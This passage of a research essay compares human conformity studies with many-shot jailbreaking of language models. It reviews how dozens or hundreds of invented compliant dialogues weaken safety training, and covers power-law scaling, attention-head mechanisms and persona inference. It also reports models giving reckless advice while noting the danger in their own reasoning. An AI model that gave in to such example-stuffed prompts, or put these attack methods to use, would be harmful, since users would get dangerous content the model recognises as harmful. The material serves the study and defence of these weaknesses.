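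That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results later that year, using statistical models to correct for this bias. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The correction depends on assumptions about which results go unpublished. The effects also varied so much that some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't.

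Also in 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two large American nudge units, including unpublished trials. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the nudges increased the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Comparable trials in academic journals had reported an average of 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to journals selecting striking results from small experiments.

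The nine-point difference in the first towel experiment is therefore typical of published trials, but much larger than the average in a full record of trials, published or not. These averages mix norm messages with other nudges, so they can't show exactly how much smaller the true effect of a towel card is. Allcott's trials are better evidence on that point because they were so large that chance had little effect on the result, and they found a small but real reduction. For most everyday behaviour, learning what others do probably changes the conduct of a few people in a hundred.

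People might respond more strongly to something closer to a many-shot prompt. A hotel guest reads one sentence about other guests, while a many-shot prompt gives the model dozens or hundreds of worked examples. Asch's participants, who heard several people answer before them on every critical trial, conformed much more than the hotel guests did.

### When the common behaviour is wrong

Most people already approve of reusing towels and saving electricity, so messages saying that others do these things reinforce the injunctive norm. In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples conflict with what the model has learned to do. The human evidence on this kind of conflict comes from studies of theft, unfairness and bribery.

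Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to take home more than a ton of fossilised wood a month, by the park's estimate. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, placed marked pieces along three paths and changed the sign at the entrance to each every two hours. Over five weekends, 2,655 visitors walked past 1,140 pieces. The wording of the signs and the share of pieces that disappeared were as follows:

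| Message on the sign | Pieces taken |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | 1.67% |

Visitors took the most wood when the sign described theft as common. The park's own signs were similar. They were written to condemn the loss of 14 tons a year, but visitors also learned from them that many others were stealing.

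The experiment had no path without a sign, so it can't show whether 7.92% was an increase, although it is often cited as proof that such signs increase theft. The numbers were also small. With the sign about past thefts, 19 of 240 pieces went missing, compared with 15 of 300 with the sign about visitors who left the wood, and that difference could be chance. The statistical tests treated every piece as a separate event, although one visitor could have taken several. The safer conclusion is that a plain request not to steal works better than a sign saying that many people do.

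*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) compared the influence of what others do with that of what others approve. It used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The researchers first influenced what dividers expected other dividers to do and to think was right. When the two expectations conflicted, dividers' choices followed what they thought others did. Once the researchers controlled for that expectation, what dividers thought others approved of made no significant difference. Other dividers' choices didn't affect how much a person could keep, so people weren't just learning that selfishness paid better than they had thought.

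That explanation is harder to exclude with bribery. In Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Taxi Driver Paradox* (2018), a bribery researcher suggests that people may often bribe because everybody else does, even though they think it is wrong. But where bribery is common, a bribe is also more likely to succeed and less likely to end in trouble.

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2015), in *Who Doesn't?*, tested the idea with a game in which students in Amsterdam ran a construction company competing for a contract. They could offer the minister a company-paid private holiday, which always brought an advantage. Of 66 students, 22 offered it. Students who thought such bribes were more common were also more likely to offer one. The odds were nearly twice as high for students whose estimate was one standard deviation higher. Another 119 students showed the same association when they gave their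 estimates after the game.

The association alone doesn't show that beliefs about others cause bribery, since someone who has just offered a bribe may like to think that most people would do the same. But in a third experiment, students who first read short statements implying that corruption was uncommon bribed less. Offering the holiday always worked in this game, so the statements could reduce bribery without changing anyone's estimate of whether a bribe would succeed.

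In *Social norms of corruption in the field*, Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022) studied this question in Manguzi, a town in South Africa. They put up 20 posters with the message that fewer and fewer people in the province paid bribes, which national surveys supported. They tested 311 people in all in a mobile laboratory, at times before, during and after the campaign. While the posters were up, people thought bribery was less common and engaged in it less often in a game played for money. The study had no comparison town, so other events during those weeks might have contributed.

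The posters could have worked without affecting anyone's sense of right and wrong. In the Manguzi game, a citizen could pay a 15-rand fee for a certificate worth 35 rand, or offer an official a 10-rand bribe. Leaving aside losses caused by other pairs' bribes, the citizen ended up with 20 rand by paying the fee, 23 if the official accepted the bribe, and 15 if the official refused it. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, offering a bribe pays better on average only when

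23*p* + 15(1 − *p*) > 20

which means that *p* has to be above 62.5%. Someone who learns from a poster that bribery is becoming rarer may lower this estimate and pay the fee out of simple prudence.

An increase in rule-breaking therefore doesn't show that people have given up the rule. The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished conventions, such as forms of dress, from moral rules, such as the one against hitting people. A convention depends on general practice, so there is little reason to keep it when everyone ignores it. The reason for a moral rule remains even when others break it, although people may break it more often when they see others do so.

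People treat littering partly as a breach of convention. In the follow-up work by Bergquist and colleagues, the sense that others disapprove of littering seemed to weaken as litter accumulated. But people widely condemn bribery even where it is rampant, so Köbis and colleagues predicted that the posters in Manguzi would change how common people thought bribery was but not how acceptable they thought it was. If that is right, others' behaviour can change what a person does without changing the person's judgment of it. The same could be true of a language model that answers a harmful request after many examples. One could test this by asking the model, after the same examples, whether the request is harmful.

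Signs of minor disorder may also affect more serious conduct. In 2008 Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg left an envelope hanging out of a mailbox in the Dutch city of Groningen, with a five-euro note visible inside. When the mailbox was clean, 13% of passers-by took the envelope. When it was covered in graffiti, 27% did. The passers-by had not seen anyone steal, but the graffiti may have made them feel less bound by rules in general, or led them to conclude that nobody was enforcing rules there. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker later criticised the experiments' methods and statistics, and the result is too uncertain to show that seeing a convention broken makes people less likely to follow a moral rule.

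## How does many-shot jailbreaking work, and on which models?

In most of the field studies, learning that others broke a rule changed the behavior of only a minority of people. Examples in a prompt can have a much larger effect on a language model. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, on requests involving deception. The model answered fewer than one request in 200 after four examples of a compliant assistant, and almost three in four after 205 examples.

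### From a few examples to hundreds

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already tried the attack with short prompts. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, they gave models up to 20 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On one standard set of such requests, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered none after one example, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20. Three smaller models had room for only 10 or 15 examples because their context windows held about 4,000 tokens. Longer windows let Anil and colleagues test hundreds of examples.

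The researchers used a model without safety training to write the invented questions and answers, and put them in random order. Prompts of different lengths ended with the same set of requests, so a higher success rate for longer prompts couldn't come from easier requests. They sent the prompts through companies' developer interfaces because the ordinary chat websites didn't let users insert invented turns.

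"Many-shot Jailbreaking" describes three kinds of test. The first used harmful requests in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The classifier that identified refusals agreed with human judgments on 98% of 2,000 trial cases. The second test asked yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, after examples in which the assistant claimed to have them. In the third, the examples showed the assistant insulting users who asked harmless questions about topics such as cooking. The insult test shows that the attack can change a model's manner as well as its willingness to give out information.

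Claude 2.0 answered the following shares of the harmful requests:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" can't mean every time, because the model still refused most requests about violence and hate after 205 examples. The researchers saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers, even with their longest prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. For discrimination, though, the rate almost doubled between 64 and 128 examples but rose by only three points between 128 and 205.

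The number of examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples, but it took 256 examples to pass 90%.

Only the personality test compared models from different companies. It covered Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. With about 128 examples, every model almost always gave the undesirable answer, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to one company's training. But 128 isn't a general threshold, because answering yes or no is a much smaller departure from a model's usual behaviour than writing a page of harmful instructions. Claude 2.0 still refused many harmful requests with that many examples.

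A separate part of the team repeated the work on Claude 2.0, using its own code and HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often than the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on the model. The attack still worked when the role tags were changed. It also worked when the final request was on a different topic from the examples, provided the examples were varied enough.

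### The power law

The success rates in the table stay near zero at first and then climb, which might suggest that the early examples do nothing. Negative log-likelihood shows a steady change from the start. Anil and colleagues found that its average follows a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies with a fixed power of another:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of examples, and K is the floor that the negative log-likelihood approaches as *n* grows. C is the height above that floor after one example, so a larger C means the harmful response starts out less likely. The exponent α determines how quickly the negative log-likelihood falls toward K as examples are added. When K is zero, the formula is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot.

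To illustrate with invented numbers, if C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a particular response, its negative log-likelihood after *n* examples is 8/√*n*. After four examples this is 8/2 = 4, so the probability of the response is e^(−4), or about 2%. After 64 examples it is 8/8 = 1, and the probability is 37%. After 256 it is 8/16 = 0.5, and the probability is 61%.

Suppose that safety training doubles C to 16. After 64 examples, the response has a probability of only 14%, and bringing it back to 37% takes 256 examples, four times as many as before. If the training had instead halved α to 0.25, reaching 37% would take 4,096 examples. If it had instead raised K to 1, the probability would never exceed 37%.

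In Anil and colleagues' experiments, safety training raised the starting point of the power-law curve but left its slope about the same, so a long enough prompt could still overcome the training. Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B for up to 48 examples, then flattened the slope with more targeted training. Their replication isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also worked on the original study.

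The worked example follows a single response because an average negative log-likelihood doesn't convert into an average probability. If two responses have probabilities of 90% and 0.01%, their average probability is about 45%, but averaging their negative log-likelihoods and converting back gives less than 1%. The fitted curve therefore shows how fast the examples take effect, but it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

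### Ordinary learning from examples and the size of the model

Anil and colleagues also gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six sets of harmless questions, including trivia, logic problems and common-sense reasoning, and the negative log-likelihood of the target answers again fell as a power law. They took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from legitimate examples.

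Anthropic also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family on the insult test. The larger models learned faster from the examples. Their curves had a larger α, and they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of insulting the user. Anthropic suggests this is because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks.

Larger models were more susceptible in the experiments on insults, but they don't always learn faster from examples. An appendix to the same study reports results for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Size made no difference to α on two ordinary test sets, one of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics. Larger models had an advantage on these sets, but it was the same at every number of examples. The formula that described both sets did not fit the psychopathy questions.

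### Why the curve doesn't settle the mechanism

These findings make ordinary in-context learning the simplest explanation of the attack, but they don't show what kind of process in-context learning is. A model could be inferring what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, or just continuing a pattern without any such inference.

Wei and colleagues' version of the inference account treats a model's output as a mixture of a harmful source and a safe one. Safety training makes the harmful source's share, λ, very small. Each example of compliance is more probable under the harmful source, so it shifts the odds towards that source, by the same arithmetic as the ideal observer's. If every example doubles those odds, only about ten more examples are needed to offset safety training that makes λ a thousand times smaller.

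This account predicts a different curve from the power law. When each example multiplies the odds by a constant factor, the safe source's remaining influence eventually shrinks exponentially, much faster than under a power law. Comparing how well the two formulas fit might tell them apart.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this on seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, using tasks that included reasoning problems, personality questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaks. They fitted the power law, two other general-purpose curves, and a formula derived by assuming that the model updates like an ideal observer. Each of the four had a typical error between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average observed probability, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. They conclude that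 the inference account is compatible with how the models behave, but don't claim to have proved it.

Power laws also appear when a model isn't learning from examples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attacks on leading models. For several of them, though not Llama 3 8B, it fits a power law in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as the number of attempts grows. Each attempt starts afresh, so the model can't have learned from earlier ones.

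Even within one simplified model, Anil and colleagues found two mechanisms that produce the same curve. In the first, the model averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, *n*, grows, their peculiarities cancel out and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The second involves attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Some attention always goes to a marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as examples accumulate. Neither mechanism requires the model to represent the assistant in the dialogue as someone whose conduct is worth copying, though neither rules that out.

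### Later models

All five models in the personality test date from 2023, and the figures for them are now history. Results from 2025 are more mixed.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Adding examples did not steadily increase the attacks' success rate. When the prompt opened with an instruction to misbehave, the success rate peaked early, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to that length.

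Kim and colleagues then filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, and found that length mattered more than the number of examples. In the earlier experiments on Claude 2.0, every added example also made the prompt longer, so some of what looked like learning from examples might have been a general weakening of safety training in long texts. Length can't be the whole explanation for Claude 2.0, since the same number of examples from a single unrelated topic didn't produce the effect. But in the models that Kim and colleagues tested, even meaningless filler, which contains no example to follow, sometimes worked as well as harmful dialogues.

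Reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, seem to be less susceptible. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, neither of which had been trained to resist them. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of harmful requests, and up to 25% of the time when the researchers reworded the requests. Both figures are hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, it was often unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

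Their arithmetic tests avoid this difficulty because every problem has one right answer. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked passage, which they filled with examples that were wrong in a regular way, such as giving 42 as the answer to everything. More examples made the model more likely to copy the error, but for any given number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. When the examples gave the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack also failed with very little reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't work out the pattern. So some reasoning may be necessary to pick up a pattern, while more reasoning lets the model detect that the pattern is wrong. On the harmful requests, extra reasoning brought no clear benefit.

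Few many-shot results have been published for the leading models of 2026. Broader tests suggest that resistance to jailbreaks in general now varies greatly between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. As of August 2026, neither an automated random search nor an expert-guided one had found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both methods found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts don't show how any of the four models responds to hundreds of invented dialogues. An attack could also succeed on a third of requests, as many-shot jailbreaking did on Claude 2.0 with 64 examples, and not count as universal.

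Protection is also uneven within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Companies have put most effort into a few dangerous areas, and a model that resists attacks there may not resist examples of an assistant being rude.

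Much of the protection also comes from classifiers outside the model, which companies use to screen inputs and outputs. These can block a harmful exchange whatever the model would have done. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tests 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models up to Opus 4.6, reports that most of the jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers, although the strongest attackers still can. These filters are one reason so little is known about how newer models respond to many-shot prompts. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because they couldn't switch the filters off. When a filter blocks a prompt, the product is safer, but researchers can't tell whether the model itself would still follow the examples.

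## What changes inside a model as the examples accumulate?

Researchers can run open models on their own computers, without a company's filters, and record what happens inside them as a many-shot prompt grows. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They made a two-dimensional map showing where the activations for ordinary harmful and harmless requests lie. They then placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of a compliant assistant.

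After one example, the request's activations lay among those of other harmful requests, and the models refused it. Each time the number of examples doubled, the activations moved towards those of harmless requests, and after 16 examples they lay entirely on the harmless side. The request hadn't changed, so the movement must have come from the text before it.

The map shows that something builds up, but not what. The model may be copying a pattern or inferring which persona to adopt. Or the examples may be strengthening its tendency to follow the context, which conflicts with its tendency to stay safe.

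### Copying a pattern

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

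*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the steps on the sequence "a b c a b". A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "c" carries a record of "b". When the model reaches the second "b", an induction head in a later layer searches for a token with a record of "b". It finds "c" and makes it more likely to come next. The circuit works the same way whatever the tokens mean, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice.

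The answer to the final request in a many-shot jailbreak doesn't appear in the prompt, so literal copying can't explain it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which match a passage to earlier ones that are similar but not identical. A new harmful request resembles the earlier requests, which were each followed by an answer, so these heads would make another answer more likely. This process wouldn't require the model to represent the assistant as an agent.

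Olsson and colleagues found that models suddenly get better at using earlier text at the point in training when induction heads form. When they changed a model's design so that these heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time instead. Removing the heads from small models also removed much of the ability. But the researchers describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, though the core principle stays the same.

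Other attention heads, called function vector heads, may matter more for learning a task. They produce a compact summary of the task in the examples, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples of the task. They then insert this output into a prompt in which they have shuffled the example answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

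Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten examples of a harmless task. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. They attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to a difference in measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a poor guide to how well it learns a task from a few examples.

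However, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B did worse on pattern tasks when the researchers blocked the matching step in only 1% of its induction heads. Some of those heads may also have been function vector heads, which help to form a summary of the task. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, while none changed in the other direction. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some, but not all, of the heads that help to form a task summary behave like induction heads. Copying may therefore be an early form of the ability to identify the task a prompt demonstrates.

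Anthropic's researchers explained their power law with a simplified model that relies on such a summary. They illustrate it with a prompt that pairs "banana" with "yellow", "grass" with "green" and "blood" with "red", and ends with "sky". In the early layers, the information in each pair collects on its last token. One attention head then averages the information from those tokens with equal weight and passes the result to the end of the prompt, where later layers use it to produce an answer. Continuing a string of identical tokens is a special case, in which the averaging head is an induction head.

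A power law follows from the averaging. Let *vᵢ* be what the head reads from example *i*, and *hₙ* the average over *n* examples. As *n* grows, *hₙ* approaches *v*, the average over all possible examples. If *f* gives the probability of a compliant answer, then near *v*, treating these quantities as single numbers,

f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(hₙ − v) + ½f″(v)(hₙ − v)²

Across many random prompts, *hₙ* is above *v* as much as it is below, so the middle term averages to zero. The squared term doesn't cancel, but its average shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as the variance of any average of independent quantities does. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit, f(*v*), as a power law with exponent 1. Quadrupling the number of examples cuts the gap to a quarter of its size.

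This derivation gives the same exponent for every model size, but Anthropic's larger models had larger exponents in the tests on insults. It also assumes that the examples affect the answer through a single head. The researchers left testing it to future work, so it shows only that averaging could produce a curve of roughly the right kind.

### Inferring a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe what a model infers from the examples and leave aside which heads do the work. They assume that a model assigns a probability to each of two possibilities, that it should answer as a particular persona or that it shouldn't. They call this probability a belief, which need not imply any conscious opinion. Their formula for a prompt with *N* examples is

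log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log odds before any examples, which is very low for a persona that training discourages. The second term is the evidence from the examples. If α were zero, every example would add the same amount, γ, as in Wei and colleagues' version of the inference account. With α between zero and one, each example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues included this discount to match the power law that others had found in many-shot prompts.

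To take an invented case, suppose the prior odds of a persona are 1 to 10,000, so that *b* is −9.21 in natural logarithms. If γ is 1.15 and α is 0.5, the evidence is 1.15·√*N*:

| Examples | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 64 | 9.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 | 18.4 | 9.2 | over 99% |

The first 16 examples multiply the odds of an answer from the persona by about 100, but such answers are still only about 1% of the total, so someone watching the model's answers would hardly notice. The next 48 examples multiply the odds by about 100 again, and half the answers then come from the persona. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even though the evidence builds up gradually and each example adds less than the last.

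Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts held up to 128 examples. In each set, the persona answered "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by repeating one word and had to connect the answers to what the questions said. Matching the persona is therefore evidence against literal copying, but the model could still have been copying answers from similar questions.

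The researchers also steered the models by changing their activations directly. For each persona, they took the average activations for answers that fit it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations in one layer made the persona more likely, and subtracting it made the persona less likely. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, just as a change in the prior would.

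Steering should therefore shift the curve sideways. In the invented case, the persona would reach even odds after 16 examples instead of 64 if steering raised the prior odds to 1 to 100, and after 144 if steering lowered them to 1 to a million. The measured curves shifted in this way. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on data that wasn't used to fit it. The average was 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

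These correlations are less decisive than they look. The held-out data covered new steering strengths but no new personas or models. The researchers included the discount to reproduce a curve that others had already observed. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini.

The formula also works on a task that doesn't involve a persona in any ordinary sense. In another test, the examples labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped. Llama 3.1 8B needed many more examples to learn the new labels than to adopt a persona, but the formula still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The good fit is therefore evidence that examples gradually outweigh whatever a model does by default, and not specifically that the model infers who is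 speaking.

On this account, safety training mainly lowers the prior. Arora and colleagues fitted their own formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted probability still levelled off at a high value. They concluded that the training made the behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples. This matches Anthropic's finding on the slope of the power-law curve, but the conclusion depends on the inference account being right, which the formula's fit doesn't establish.

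### Conflict between following the context and staying safe

A model could also pick up the pattern, recognize that continuing it would be harmful, and continue it anyway. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation for a related effect in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Earlier work on emergent misalignment found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, may lead it to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Afonin and colleagues asked whether examples in a prompt can have the same effect without such training.

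Researchers gave 11 models from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and xAI 16 examples of bad advice in one field (medicine, finance or extreme sports), then asked them harmless questions about other subjects. In a second version, the examples were false answers that weren't harmful in themselves, such as superstitions and common misconceptions. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the answers. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time in a check of 136 answers.

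Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers, meaning harmful or badly misleading ones. With examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers from most of the models were misaligned, and the highest rate came from Gemini 3 Pro after the examples that were merely false. Larger models were usually more susceptible than smaller ones from the same company, and turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't help. One Qwen model never showed the effect, and earlier researchers had found no sign of it in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code.

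Unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, the user here asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer. But neither kind of answer appears in the examples, so in both cases the model has to apply something from them to a new request.

Afonin and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote before giving misaligned answers. Of 264 sampled passages, 67% contained "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". One question came from a beginner who planned to try out scuba equipment in the sea without taking a course. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning described a choice between keeping to the pattern of wrong answers and giving safe advice. It included the words "Providing safety warnings would break the pattern", and the model told the user that nothing bad would happen. In another run with the same question, the model put safety first and listed the ways the dive could be fatal.

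Counting words gives only weak evidence, since a model could use "dangerous" to describe the earlier examples without judging its own answer. The model's text may also leave out part of how it arrived at the answer. But the scuba passages show that a model can describe the danger and still give the bad advice.

Afonin and colleagues tested the idea of a conflict by telling models, at the start of the prompt, to prioritise either safety or the context. If two tendencies compete, an instruction that favours one should change the outcome. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after the false but harmless examples.

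| Model | No added instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The safety instruction lowered the rate in all four models. The context instruction raised it in three, but not in Grok 4. These results fit the conflict account, but persona inference also predicts them. An instruction to put safety first is evidence about what kind of assistant should answer, so it should lower the odds of a careless assistant. In Gemini 3 Pro, the safety instruction cut the odds of a misaligned answer from about 1 in 3 to about 1 in 80. That is a shift of about −3.3 in the log odds in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, much like the effect of steering.

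The spread to other subjects is also easier to explain if the model infers something from the examples. None of the examples in the medical set is about money, so a model that gives reckless financial advice afterwards must have inferred something more general, perhaps that this assistant is careless or that wrong answers are wanted. The conflict account also needs this step, because a model can't be drawn towards "following the context" on a new subject unless it has inferred what that would mean there. The instructions therefore don't favour the conflict account over persona inference.

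A stronger test would run the same instructions with different numbers of examples. If an instruction acts like a change in the prior, it should shift the log odds by the same amount after 4 examples as after 32. If it instead changes how much weight the model gives the context, its effect should grow with the number of examples, because there is more context to weigh.

The idea that continuation and refusal conflict would be more convincing if the two tendencies used different parts of the model. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. The jailbreak they studied exploits a model's tendency to continue a text, but doesn't use a long series of examples. They switched off attention heads one at a time, and labelled a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often and a continuation head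 if it succeeded less often.

They also amplified the heads. On one standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 16% of the time on the unmodified Llama 2. Amplifying three safety heads reduced this to 4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%. Adjusting randomly chosen heads in a related test made little difference, so the effect seems specific to the labelled heads.

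The labels describe how the heads affect the attack's success rate. A "continuation" head may not continue patterns in general, and it may not be an induction head. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the same competition occurs in other kinds of attack. Their results don't establish whether many-shot prompts work by strengthening continuation heads, by weakening safety heads or in some other way.

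### Rival accounts or different levels?

Marr's distinction between what a system does and how it does it resolves much of the apparent disagreement. The persona formula describes how a model's answers should change with the evidence, while induction heads and function vector heads are candidate mechanisms for that change. Bigelow and colleagues leave open what procedure carries out the updating, so their formula could be right even if attention heads do it by matching and averaging.

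In Anthropic's simplified model, this might happen because the marker at the start of the text takes some of the averaging head's attention. If the marker attracts as much attention as ten examples, it takes half the head's attention when the prompt has ten examples and a tenth when it has 90. The marker would work much like a prior, keeping the language model close to its default behaviour until the examples outweigh it.

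The persona formula and the averaging model don't match exactly. In the persona formula, evidence keeps adding up, so the probability of the persona eventually approaches 100%. In the averaging model, more examples make the summary more accurate but not stronger, so the probability of compliance can level off below 100%. Long enough prompts could reveal the difference, but the experiments on Claude 2.0 showed no plateau up to the longest prompts tried, so they can't distinguish the two.

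Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples changes a model's activations in roughly the way that a little training on them would, although its weights stay the same. Their derivation keeps only the linear part of the change, so it is accurate only when the change is small. Moving a request from refusal to compliance may not be a small change. If the argument holds, it is compatible with the model inferring what the examples have in common, since training is also a way of learning this.

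The inference and conflict explanations can also be combined. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies Wei and colleagues' mixture of a harmful and a safe source to models that handle both images and text. On this view, a conflict between the two sources reflects the model's uncertainty partway through the examples.

The evidence still conflicts on whether the examples change a model's assessment of the request or only its response. Chen and colleagues found that the model's activations moved into the region of harmless requests, as if it no longer classed the request as harmful. But Afonin and colleagues found that models often mentioned the danger in their reasoning. Both findings could be true of the same model if the activations reflect whether it is about to refuse rather than whether it recognizes harm.

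Deng and colleagues' work shows that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. They asked the models to reverse their usual replies, accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so accepting a harmful request showed that the model had recognised the harm. Llama 2 normally identified 89% of harmful requests, but only 52% with its safety heads switched off. In Qwen 2.5, switching off the safety heads left the figure at 97%, so that model's safety heads seem to control refusal without affecting recognition.

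The same question arose with Asch's participants, some of whom came to doubt their own eyes while others gave an answer they knew was wrong. If many-shot prompts change a model's assessment of what is acceptable, the process partly resembles informational influence. If the model still classes the request as harmful but complies anyway, its behavior is closer to conforming in public while disagreeing in private, though there is no evidence that the model seeks approval. Giving models the reversed-reply task after 0, 16 and 256 examples would show which happens.

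## Do language models also follow a reported majority?

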